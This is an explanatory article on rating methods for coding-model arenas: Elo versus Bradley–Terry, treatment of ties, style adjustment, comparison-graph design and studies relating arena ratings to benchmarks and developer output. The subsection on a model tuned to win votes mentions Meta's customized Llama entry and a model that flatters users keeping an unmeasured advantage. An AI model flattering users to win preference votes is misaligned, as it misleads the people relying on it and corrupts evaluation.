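| Method | Order kept, Chatbot Arena | Order kept, controlled study | Prediction, Chatbot Arena | Prediction, controlled study |
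|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Bradley–Terry preserved the voters' order best but predicted worse than Elo on Chatbot Arena. Daynauth and colleagues attribute the worse predictions to the uneven numbers of matches. The result is still odd, because both methods predict with the same formula and Bradley–Terry ratings are chosen to fit the votes. Daynauth and colleagues' prediction score gives every pairing equal weight, however few votes it has, which may be part of the explanation. This result alone doesn't show that Elo predicts better.

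For anyone planning a small study, the controlled set is more informative. All four methods predicted about equally well there, and the Bradley–Terry ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with a ranking by win rate. If every model meets every other equally often, the two rankings are always the same. A team with a balanced schedule therefore shouldn't expect a more complex method to change the winner, though a Bradley–Terry fit also estimates the rating gaps between models and the uncertainty intervals.

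Elo was also the most sensitive to its settings. Daynauth and colleagues tried 100 values of each method's adjustable parameter and found that the best K was below 32, the value commonly used in earlier AI studies. They then tested the averaging remedy with K = 25, using 10,000 random orderings in each of two runs. Two models swapped places between the runs, and the gap between them was more than ten points both times.

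They conclude that averaging isn't enough, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. An average over 10,000 orderings should be accurate to about half a point, so random shuffling can hardly explain a reversal that large. Something else probably differed between the runs. The better argument against averaging is that it takes thousands of passes through the votes to approximate what one Bradley–Terry fit gives directly, and it still requires choosing K.

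### What to do with ties

About a quarter of the votes on WebDev Arena were for a tie or "both bad". The model above has no outcome for these votes. The simplest solution is to drop them, but LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, and the usual code does the same with "both bad".

Dropping ties and counting them as half-wins can give noticeably different rating gaps. Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 45 prefer A, 30 prefer B and 25 can't decide. Without the ties, A has 60% of the votes and leads by 70 points. With each tie as half a win, A has 57.5% and leads by 53. If both models fail at most requests, nearly all the votes will be "both bad", and counting these as half-wins will make the models look almost equal even if one is clearly better whenever either succeeds.

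Statisticians have had formulas for ties since the 1960s. Fang and colleagues mention the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which both treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. With $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}$, Davidson's version is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B+\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}{\pi_A+\pi_B+\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}$$

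The number $\nu$ measures how readily raters call a tie, and the fit estimates it from the votes along with the strengths. In Rao and Kupper's version, a model wins only if it is ahead by more than a threshold, and anything closer is a tie. This gives $P(A \text{ wins}) = \pi_A/(\pi_A+\eta\pi_B)$, where $\eta \geq 1$ sets the threshold. For the 100 raters above, Davidson's formula gives A a lead of 70 points, the same as if their tied votes were dropped. In a larger arena, ties affect the ratings because the formula predicts more of them between models of similar strength. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) also lets the tendency to tie differ between pairs of models.

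All of these treat a tie as some evidence that the models are close. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question this. They took about 160,000 battles from Chatbot Arena's text, search and image arenas, of which 30–40% were ties, and predicted each result in order before updating the ratings. When they skipped the updates for ties, predictions improved under all four rating systems they tried, even though they still had to predict the ties. Elo gained most, with a 3% relative improvement. In the search arena, its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping updates for randomly chosen votes instead made no difference, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer updates.

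One study suggests that ties mostly reflect the request. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade 3,000 requests from 0 to 5 for difficulty and objectivity, and found that ties were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. This makes sense for code, where two models may tie because both write a correct function to sort a list of dates, yet differ a great deal on a harder task.

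Their other finding is less persuasive. Ties were about equally common whatever the gap between the two models' ratings, except in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, where they were 4–11% less common. But the tie formulas don't predict a much bigger effect. If equal models tie 25% of the time, Davidson's formula predicts that models 200 points apart will tie 22% of the time, about 11% less often.

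Whether to drop ties also depends on the question. The decisive votes are enough to find out which model is better when there is a visible difference. But a firm deciding whether to pay more for A should also know that in a quarter of cases its engineers couldn't tell or didn't care. One rating can't convey both, so it helps to publish the share of ties next to it.

### One strength per model

A Bradley–Terry fit removes the effects of vote order and K, but it assumes that votes are independent, which is doubtful when the same person casts forty of them. It also assumes that each model has one fixed strength against every opponent. For 90 models, it therefore describes 4,005 possible pairings with 89 free parameters, and it can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

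Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested these assumptions on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis, Go and 1.49 million votes from Chatbot Arena. When they added terms to the Bradley–Terry model, the fit improved by more than chance would explain in all eight, so strictly speaking the model is wrong for each of them.

For Chatbot Arena the error seems too small to matter much. With that many votes, a test will detect tiny departures from any model. Tang, Wang and Jin also scored several methods on how well they predicted each next vote. Lower scores are better, and random guessing gets 0.693. Elo's method scored 0.661. A method that tracks each pair's own record, and so doesn't assume that each model has a single strength, scored 0.662, so dropping that assumption didn't improve prediction. Both scores are close to 0.693 because individual votes are hard to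 predict even with good ratings.

A fixed strength is a more serious simplification if the work varies a lot, and the most dramatic evidence comes from contest ratings like CodeElo's, which don't use votes. Such a rating is the number $r$ that solves

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+10^{(r-r_i)/400}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's place in the results and $r_i$ is the rating of the $i$th human contestant. Each term is the chance that contestant $i$ beats the model, so $r$ is the rating at which the model's expected place is about $m$.

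Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, calculated such ratings for five models under different conditions. The contests penalize wrong answers that come before a right one, so submitting a model's failed programs before its correct one lowered its rating by up to 394 points. DeepSeek v3.1 got 2070 in contests of the second-hardest division and 948 in the easiest. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 the first time it attempted eight contests and 1483 the third time, with nothing changed. With only two contests per division, some of these extremes are surely luck. But effects like these may help explain why DeepSeek first reported 2029 for its R1 model and later 1530 for the same version.

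This problem differs from the effect of vote order in an arena, and a Bradley–Terry fit wouldn't solve it, because the model's actual results changed, not just the arithmetic. Arena ratings average over requests, which hides the same kind of variation. A model that is excellent at games and poor at forms gets a single rating in between that doesn't describe its performance on either.

Elo's method also has an advantage when strength changes over time. Tang, Wang and Jin point out that its update is a form of online gradient descent, a way of learning from data that arrives in sequence. With suitable step sizes, its average prediction error gets close to that of the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight, even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong or strengths drift. The guarantee improves slowly, with the square root of the number of votes per model. It also requires step sizes that shrink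 over time, so it doesn't apply to a leaderboard that keeps K fixed at 32.

A constant K makes older votes count for less. With K = 32 and opponents of similar strength, a vote from fifty matches ago has only about a tenth of the weight of the latest one. If a model suddenly improves, its rating covers half the distance to its new level in about 15 matches, compared with about 120 when K = 4. Discounting older votes suits competitors who improve, and Angelopoulos and colleagues themselves used an online score for RedTeam Arena, which ranks human players together with models. For a released model that stays the same, it wastes useful votes, which is a problem in a study with only 200.

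Models offered as online services are the difficult case, because the company can replace them without changing the name. LMSYS had originally counted two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, as one model. When it separated them for the new fit, the March version had 1201 points and the June version 1152, which means the March version would be expected to win about 57 of 100 votes between them. If LMSYS had kept them together, the fit would have given them a single rating between the two. LMSYS wasn't sure that the model had become worse, since the site's users might have changed over the summer, or the March version might have benefited from never meeting the newer models. To check, it put the March version back online, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

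If the operator knows that a model has changed, giving each version its own entry is better than relying on Elo to follow the change. To detect silent updates, the operator can fit each month's votes separately and check whether a model's rating moves by more than its interval, but this takes a lot of votes per month. An arena with only a few hundred votes in total can do little more than finish quickly and record the exact version of every model it tested.

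## What a vote rewards: correctness, appearance and usefulness

Ratings show which generator's output raters prefer, but someone choosing a code generator also wants programs that work, are secure and are easy to change. Votes are a good guide to these qualities only if raters notice them and care about them when they vote.

### What raters check

Most raters test quickly. Zhuo and colleagues logged what people did with the running programs in BigCodeArena, and 72% of 5,557 sessions lasted 30 seconds or less. Only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In sessions with React apps, the most common kind, people clicked about six times on average. Raters can find a dead button or an ugly layout in half a minute, but they can't tell by looking at a site whether it protects the passwords it stores.

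More time might not have changed many votes, though. Zhuo and colleagues asked two experienced programmers to judge 470 of the comparisons again, blind, with up to ten minutes for each. The programmers agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83%). But ten minutes of clicking through a program won't reveal most security holes either, so the programmers may have missed the same faults as the original voters.

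Voters seem to give less weight to maintainability, which they can't see on the screen. *CriterAlign* (2026) describes a method for getting an AI model to predict which of two programs people will prefer. The model is told to weigh correctness and interface design most heavily and to treat maintainability as secondary, because people often care more about features they can see.

People do look harder at code when the task gives them a reason to. In the experiment in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), reviewers had to choose between fixes for a vulnerability. They cited the security of the fix in 45% of their answers and maintainability in about 20%. They also rejected patches that left the hole open, even when those patches were easier to understand. This suggests that raters' attention depends a lot on what they think they are judging. A visitor who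 asks an arena for a chess game is unlikely to inspect it as a security reviewer would. (Careful readers can also disagree for reasons unrelated to correctness, for example over how many comments code should have, one of the matters of taste in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026).)

Votes on code in ordinary chats seem to reward correctness along with something else. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave 31 models programming problems with five extra instructions each, such as a maximum line length or a limit on the number of branches in a function. A script could check each instruction, and ordinary tests checked whether the program worked. A score combining instruction following and correctness matched LMArena's coding ratings better than either did alone. On realistic tasks, advanced models differed most in how well they followed instructions.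 LMArena's users hadn't asked for these particular rules, but a model that keeps its lines short when told to may also be careful in other ways that users did notice.

### Adjusting ratings for style

If raters like bold text, a model that uses a lot of it will get a higher rating than an equally good model that doesn't. Style adjustment tries to remove this advantage. It adds columns to the Bradley–Terry regression for features of presentation, each containing the difference between the two answers, such as the number of bold phrases in A's answer minus the number in B's. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced this to Chatbot Arena's ratings in August 2024, for length and formatting. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, use the same approach with more features:

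$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the difference in feature $f$, measured in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that difference is associated with winning. When two answers have the same presentation, every $\Delta_f$ is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The adjusted strength $\theta$ therefore estimates how a model would do if all answers had the same style.

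The regression can estimate $\gamma_f$ because a model's style varies from one answer to the next. If A beats B more often when A's answer has more bold phrases than usual, the estimate for bold goes up. If A always used ten more bold phrases than B, votes between the two couldn't show whether raters liked the bold or the model.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a lead of 70 rating points, and A's answers always contain one standard deviation more bold text than B's. Zilinskas and colleagues estimate that this much extra bold text raises the odds of winning by 19%, which is equivalent to 30 rating points. The adjusted lead is then 40 points, so A would be expected to win about 56% of votes if both models used the same amount of bold text.

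Their votes come from Compar:IA, a chat arena that the French government opened in October 2024. They analyzed 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations, with 116 models in the rankings, and measured only the text on the screen when the user voted. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. The estimates depend heavily on what else the regression includes.

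| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Long answers tend to have more bold, headers and lists, so a regression that includes only one of these features attributes the others' effects to it. In the regression with the most variables, length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning and a more varied vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds. The effect of bold on a single vote is modest, since 11% higher odds raise an answer's chance of winning an even match from 50% to about 53%.

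In a regression that included only formatting features, bold was associated with 28.1% higher odds of winning and code blocks with 13.1% across 9,749 votes on coding requests. These figures are rough because Zilinskas and colleagues identified the requests with keyword rules they hadn't validated. Bold was associated with 30.1% higher odds when the user had sent one message, but only 7.4% when they had sent more. Perhaps people rely less on looks once they have seen how a model responds to corrections, but users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

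Small effects on single votes can add up to large changes in rank, because each model's tendencies are consistent and many models have similar ratings. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th, although the adjusted and original ratings had a correlation of 0.985. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies its own adjustment for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st.

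That isn't independent evidence of an improvement, though it would look like one to anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was one of the best models. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly weakened the match on all seven, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. Adjusting for everything weakened it on six. The exception was Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark, where the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.54, but only ten models were available for that comparison.

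Adjusting ratings for style is difficult mainly because style and quality often go together. A model may use headers because it has organized its answer well, and an answer may be longer because it covers a case that the other one missed. On Compar:IA, models that used more formatting also tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because formatting misled voters or because good models wrote well-structured answers, and adjustment subtracts the association in both cases. To separate the two explanations, an arena would have to show people the same content with randomly chosen formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend such experiments and suggest publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings until then. This seems right, because a large change in the ranking after adjustment is at least a warning that presentation may matter.

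It isn't clear what an arena should adjust for when users vote on finished web apps. It could adjust for the number of colors or animations, but if a user asked for an attractive home page, that would remove part of what the model was asked to do. Adjustment makes more sense for the chat text around the code, such as a long explanation with many headings, because users won't publish it.

### A model tuned to win votes

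A company can also train a model to win votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a model in Chatbot Arena under the name Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. After users raised questions, the arena's operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison, that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators released more than 2,000 of the battle results, added the version of Llama 4 Maverick from the model-sharing site Hugging Face to the arena, and changed their policies.

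The immediate problem was that the rated version differed from the one developers could download. Tuning a model to please people is acceptable in itself, and it should produce more useful programs if raters reward them. But it will also strengthen whatever raters reward by mistake. Style adjustment corrects only for measured features, so a model that flatters its users could keep that advantage if no one measures flattery.

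### When pairwise comparisons agree with accuracy

The best case for pairwise rankings comes from questions with known answers. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked models on each of five benchmarks in two ways. The first ranking used the share of questions each model got right. For the second, a judge chose between two models' answers without seeing the correct one, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned these choices into ratings. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers.

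The judges were all AI models. Remeli and Hardt used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the main judge and repeated the comparisons with four others. The table gives Kendall's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if both rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they disagree on half the pairs.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models ranked | Correlation, main judge | Range over five judges |
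|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 492 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.73–0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 126 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.51–0.82 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 500 | 11 | 0.56 | 0.16–0.82 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,318 | 27 | 0.85 | 0.59–0.87 |
| Big Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 4,583 | 13 | 0.85 | 0.74–0.90 |

With the main judge, the two rankings disagreed on only 6–9% of pairs on four of the benchmarks, but on about 20% on SimpleQA. Even the SimpleQA result is better than one might expect, because the judge could answer only 4.9% of those questions correctly. When it instead marked single answers as right or wrong, the resulting ranking had 38% of pairs in the wrong order. Remeli and Hardt's headline figure, a correlation above 0.9, uses Spearman's measure, which usually gives higher numbers than Kendall's.

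In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the choice. Adjusting for length and formatting hardly changed the ranking. When Remeli and Hardt used only these comparisons, the average correlation fell only from 0.80 to 0.68. It stayed this high partly because weaker models often repeated themselves after giving their final answer, which the judges disliked, so an answer's appearance was a clue to the model's accuracy.

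They tested this by adding repetition to answers that had none, with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. When both answers were right or both wrong, adding repetition to the first answer cut its chance of being chosen from 65% to 29%. When only one was right, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance, though that test had only 108 pairs. If people judge similarly, polish will decide many votes between two working programs but will seldom make a broken one win, provided the rater notices it's broken.

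That condition is a lot to assume for code. Remeli and Hardt asked judges which answer they were more confident was correct, whereas an arena asks which they prefer. None of the benchmarks was about programming, and all the questions had a right answer. They also didn't test models that companies had trained to win comparisons, as Meta had done. Their results are good evidence that pairwise voting can recover an accuracy ranking when judges are looking for accuracy, but they don't show whether visitors to a code arena are looking for it.

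### Arena rankings and coding benchmarks

If people judged code mostly by its correctness, arena rankings should resemble rankings from coding tests. Chi and colleagues found that Copilot Arena's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.10 with LiveBench, −0.15 with LiveCodeBench and −0.10 with BigCodeBench, so a model's benchmark rank barely predicted its arena rank. The correlation with Chatbot Arena was higher, at 0.48 for its general ranking and 0.62 for its coding ranking.

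Chi and colleagues conclude that human votes probably capture something that benchmarks miss, and they also point to differences in the tasks. Both explanations are plausible. A contest problem comes with a full description, while a programmer in the middle of a file needs a few lines that fit the surrounding code. But the study compared only ten models, and fewer in some cases. With ten models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.65 to be clearly distinguishable from zero, so even 0.62 could be due to chance. The true correlation with the benchmarks could also be much higher than these figures. Copilot Arena's users also judged code without running it there, so some of them may have accepted completions that later failed.

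BigCodeArena's ranking was somewhat closer to the benchmarks. Its correlation was 0.43 with BigCodeBench, 0.50 with WebDev Arena and 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking. When Zhuo and colleagues used only its votes on plain web pages, the correlation with WebDev Arena rose to 0.68. These correlations also call for caution because the ranking covers only ten models.

BigCodeArena's raters could see the programs run, but Zhuo and colleagues didn't have a second group vote without seeing them run, so they couldn't measure how this changed human votes. They tested AI judges instead. Fifteen models predicted the 4,731 human votes, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it, such as screenshots and error messages. Thirteen were more accurate with the results, while the other two, both versions of the open model InternVL3, were less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from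 54.6% to 63.8%, and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved from 58.7% to 66.2%. Qwen's gain was largest on diagrams, from 56.4% to 76.5%.

These gains show that what happened on the screen influenced the votes, but not that it made them more accurate. The judges were trying to match people who had seen the programs run, so having the same information should help them whether or not those people voted accurately. Running code probably does improve votes, since a crash is easier to notice on the screen than in the source. But it also gives raters more to look at besides correctness, and a beautiful page may distract them from a fault in its code.

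### Higher scores and finished work

Votes and test scores may matter little to a buyer if a better model doesn't help programmers finish more work. This is hard to measure, because people who use the newest model may be more skilled or may give it their hardest tasks. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, got around this problem by studying a forced switch between models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, against Fable 5's 80.0%.

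Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The measure was the share of their pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, that someone merged into the project within seven days. For a pull request that developer $i$ opened on day $t$, the model was

$$M = a_i + d_t + b_1\,\text{Before} + b_2\,\text{First} + b_3\,\text{Restored} + e$$

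$M$ is 1 if someone merged the request in time and 0 if not. $a_i$ accounts for each developer's usual merge rate, $d_t$ for anything that affected everyone on a given day, and $e$ for whatever remains unexplained. The three named variables mark the Fable users' requests from before the release, during the first three days, and after access returned, so each $b$ compares one of these periods with the suspension. The effect of having Fable 5 is the average of $b_2$ and $b_3$.

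It came to 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also studied 1,208 cases in which developers switched to a newer model during one of five other upgrades in 2026. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The number of merged requests per week didn't clearly rise, and the share that failed automated checks stayed about the same.

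The merge rate is a crude measure, however. Before the upgrades, 95% of requests were already merged within a week, which left almost no room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 requests from the suspension study, developers had merged 95% of their own, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer thought the work was done, and is weak evidence of whether the code was good or how long it took to write. Hua could also identify the model only when a request's description named it, as about 1% of merged requests made with Claude Code did. After access returned, the developers named Fable 5 in only 27% of the requests in the study, so the average effect of access understates any benefit from using it. For a request that used Fable 5, Hua estimated a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval of −2.6 to +8.0.

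Hua suspects that developers mostly give these models tasks that the older ones could already do. This would explain the result even if the newer models are better. They may be better at harder tasks that people don't yet give them, or they may save time, which the merge rate doesn't measure.

Hua tested benchmark scores, so the results don't directly measure what a higher arena rating is worth. Votes are more sensitive than merge rates because a rater can prefer one program over another even when a developer would have merged either. But that preference may have no effect on whether the work gets done.

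## How the choice of pairs and prompts moves ratings

An arena chooses which models meet, and its users choose most of the tasks. If each model has one fixed strength, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the choice of pairs affects only the precision of the ratings. Two different schedules would eventually give the same ratings, though one might need many more votes. But if a model's chance of winning depends on the opponent or the task in ways that a single strength rating can't represent, different schedules give different ratings, however many votes the arena collects.

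### Which models the votes connect

A comparison graph shows each model as a point and joins two models with a line if raters compared them, labeled with the number of votes on that pair. Two models' ratings are comparable only if a path of lines connects them. If a firm's web team compares A with B and its data team compares C with D, no path connects A and C, but software may still print all four ratings on one scale. A fit that penalizes large strengths gives both groups the same average rating, so the better of two poor models can rank above the worse of two excellent ones.

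A connected graph still doesn't guarantee finite ratings. Fang and colleagues give the full condition, which dates from 1957. Ratings are finite exactly when, for every split of the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten some model in the other. The programmer's arena fails this condition because its leader is undefeated. A single loss can be enough to make a rating finite. For example, a model with eight wins and one loss against the same opponent gets a lead of 361 points.

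Whole groups of models can have the same problem. If three new models beat three old ones in every vote between the groups, a plain fit can rank the models within each group but can't give a finite estimate of the gap between old and new.

### Three models and 200 votes

The standard error of a rating gap is the typical size of its chance error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If two nearly equal models have *n* decisive votes between them, each model's share of those votes has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. Near an even split, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the gap has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points, or 35 points with 100 votes.

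Suppose a team can collect 200 votes on three nearly equal models. It could compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, which makes the comparison graph a chain. The estimated gap between A and C is then the sum of the other two gaps, each with a standard error of 35 points. These errors are independent, so their squares add, and the standard error of the gap between A and C is √(35² + 35²), or about 49 points.

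If the team instead spreads its votes evenly over all three pairs, A and C meet about 67 times. Their direct votes give an estimate with a standard error of 43 points, and their votes against B give a second estimate with an error of 60. The Bradley–Terry fit combines the two, which lowers the error to 35.

| Votes on A–B, B–C and A–C | Error of A–B gap | Error of B–C gap | Error of A–C gap |
|---|---|---|---|
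| 100, 100, 0 | 35 | 35 | 49 |
| 67, 67, 66 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The even schedule is better for A and C and no worse for the other pairs. With the chain, the team would need 400 votes instead of 200 to compare A and C as precisely.

A link with few votes makes more rating gaps uncertain in a larger graph. If two groups of models have thousands of votes within each group but only 10 between them, all on one pair, the rating gap between any model in one group and any model in the other has a standard error of at least 110 points. Someone who looks only at each model's total votes would not notice this uncertainty.

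In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,000 votes on seven models with true ratings from 1000 to 1450. When every model could meet every other, the fitted ratings recovered the true order. When each met only some of the others, four models ended up in the wrong places. The paper describes the graph of these limited pairings as both sparse and disconnected. More votes on the same pairs would eventually correct the order if the graph were sparse but connected, but they could not establish the order between separate parts of a disconnected graph.

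### When three models beat each other in a circle

Raters may prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A, for example because they notice different faults in different pairs. If the first model in each of these pairs wins 60% of the votes, no set of ratings can reproduce all three results, so the ratings depend on how often each pair is compared.

| Pairs that met, 100 votes each | First | Second | Third | Gap from first to third |
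|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Tie | Tie | Tie | 0 |
| A–B and B–C | A | B | C | 141 |
| B–C and C–A | B | C | A | 141 |
| C–A and A–B | C | A | B | 141 |

The organizer can make any of the three models rank first by choosing which pair to leave out. Even a million votes per pair would give the same four rankings.

The same thing can happen when a pair has only a few votes instead of none. With 100 votes on A–B, 100 on B–C and only 20 on C–A, the fit puts A 40 points above B and 80 above C, although C won 12 of its 20 votes against A. Those 20 votes are too few to outweigh the 200 votes on the other two pairs, which together favour the order A, B, C.

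Reweighting can fix this case. In the Chatbot Arena fit, LMSYS divided each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair, so the ratings are calculated as if all pairs had been compared equally often. In the example, each of the 20 votes would count five times, and the three models would tie. But reweighting makes the result depend more on a small number of votes. If the models were nearly equal, it would raise the standard error of the A–C gap from about 42 points to 54. It also can't correct for a pair that was never compared.

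Apparent cycles are easy to find in real data. In LMSYS's win rates from January 2024, Mixtral 8x7B won 51% of votes against GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo won 51% against Claude 2.1, and Claude 2.1 won 52% against Mixtral. Each pair had between 351 and 869 votes, so chance could easily explain all three margins. Consistent with this, Tang, Wang and Jin found that dropping the assumption of a single strength per model didn't improve predictions for Chatbot Arena. Cycles are a reason to prefer a balanced schedule, but there is little sign that they distort ratings much in large arenas.

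### How the mix of requests changes the order

Differences between tasks are a bigger concern. Suppose model F wins 65% of votes against model G on front-end requests but only 40% on algorithms. Their overall ratings then depend on the mix of requests raters submit.

| Share of front-end requests | F's share of votes | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | F leads by 70 |
| 40% | 50% | Tie |
| 20% | 45% | G leads by 35 |

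All three results are correct for the mix of tasks that produced them. A firm that mostly writes algorithms should choose G even if F is rated well ahead in an arena where most prompts ask for web pages.

The choice of prompts can move ratings a lot, even within one programming language. LMSYS compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 requests from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 65% on Python basics. Those win rates correspond to rating gaps of about 585 and 108 points. Thirty requests is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The easier questions probably left GPT-4 less room to show its advantage.

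Chi and colleagues looked for similar differences in Copilot Arena. They compared each of the 45 model pairs' win rates on two kinds of work and counted the pairs whose win rates differed by more than 16.6 percentage points.

| Comparison | Pairs with a large change |
|---|---|
| Front-end and back-end work against algorithms | 14 of 45 |
| Long against short surrounding code | 8 of 45 |
| Filling a gap against continuing a file | 7 of 45 |
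| Other languages against Python | 3 of 45 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that the task matters much more than the language. They are probably right, but they had few votes for each pair of models. Algorithm problems made up 18% of the data, or about 46 votes per pair on average, so a few changes this big would happen by chance. Some of the detailed results also look like chance. On front-end and back-end work, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did better against four opponents, while the 405-billion version did worse against four and better against one.

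BigCodeArena offers a different kind of check. A user who asks for a dashboard without naming a framework may get a React app from one model and a Streamlit app from the other, and the vote then partly compares the frameworks. Zhuo and colleagues therefore refitted the ratings using only votes where both programs ran in the same environment, and again using only votes where the language matched. (They describe this as programming language in one place and natural language in another. The first makes more sense, since both models always get the same request.)

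The order hardly changed, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini stayed on top in all three rankings. With matched languages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved closer to them and GPT-4o fell slightly further behind. The choice of framework or language therefore doesn't seem to explain the main ranking.

This check doesn't show what would happen with a different mix of topics. About 36% of BigCodeArena's requests were for web design, 23% for problem solving, 16% for games and 3% for diagrams. o3-mini, o1-mini and o1 did well on every topic, so a different mix shouldn't change their ranks much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was especially strong on creative coding, which was only 8% of requests, and would presumably be rated higher if there were more of them. Results for rare categories need more caution. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best win rate in Rust, but a model needed only three conversations in a language to be included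 in the comparison.

The mix of requests also changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that English fell from over 80% of requests on Chatbot Arena in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025, while the share of coding and mathematics grew. Arenas retire old models, so the ratings of those models rest on requests from an earlier period, while the models that remain also face the new mix.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B had a 90% chance of beating D on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 votes were mostly on the first kind and the next 1,000 mostly on the second. When D left halfway through, the final ranking of the four models differed from the ranking when D stayed. Retirement can therefore reorder the models that remain, but a swing from 90% to 20% is extreme, so the simulation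 provides little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

For a buyer, the best remedy is to rate models separately on each kind of work, then weight the ratings by how much of each kind the firm does. Each separate rating has fewer votes, though, which makes it less precise.

### How arenas choose pairs

The simplest rule gives every pair the same chance. It spreads votes evenly, but a new model waits a long time for a usable rating. BigCodeArena gives each model a weight, and the chance of choosing a pair is proportional to the product of the two weights:

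$$p(i,j) = \frac{w_i\,w_j}{\sum_{k<\ell} w_k\,w_\ell}$$

Zhuo and colleagues gave established models equal sampling weights and temporarily gave newcomers higher ones. If ten established models each have a weight of 1 and a newcomer has a weight of 3, the newcomer appears in 40% of comparisons instead of the 18% it would with a weight of 1.

Other pairing rules are designed to get more information from each vote. A vote between equal models is the most informative about their rating gap, because its result is the hardest to predict. The information in a vote is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the favourite's chance of winning. Compared with a vote between equals, a vote carries 92% as much information at a gap of 100 points, 73% at 200 points and 33% at 400 points. Pairing similar models therefore saves many votes if the field ranges from very weak to very strong, but hardly any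 if all the candidates are good.

LMSYS proposed an active sampling rule for Chatbot Arena, which favours the pairs whose confidence intervals would shrink most with one more vote:

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_a^2}{n_a+1}}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of votes on pair $a$ so far, and $\hat\sigma_a^2$ is its estimated variance. If two pairs have the same estimated variance, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to be chosen next as one with 1,000.

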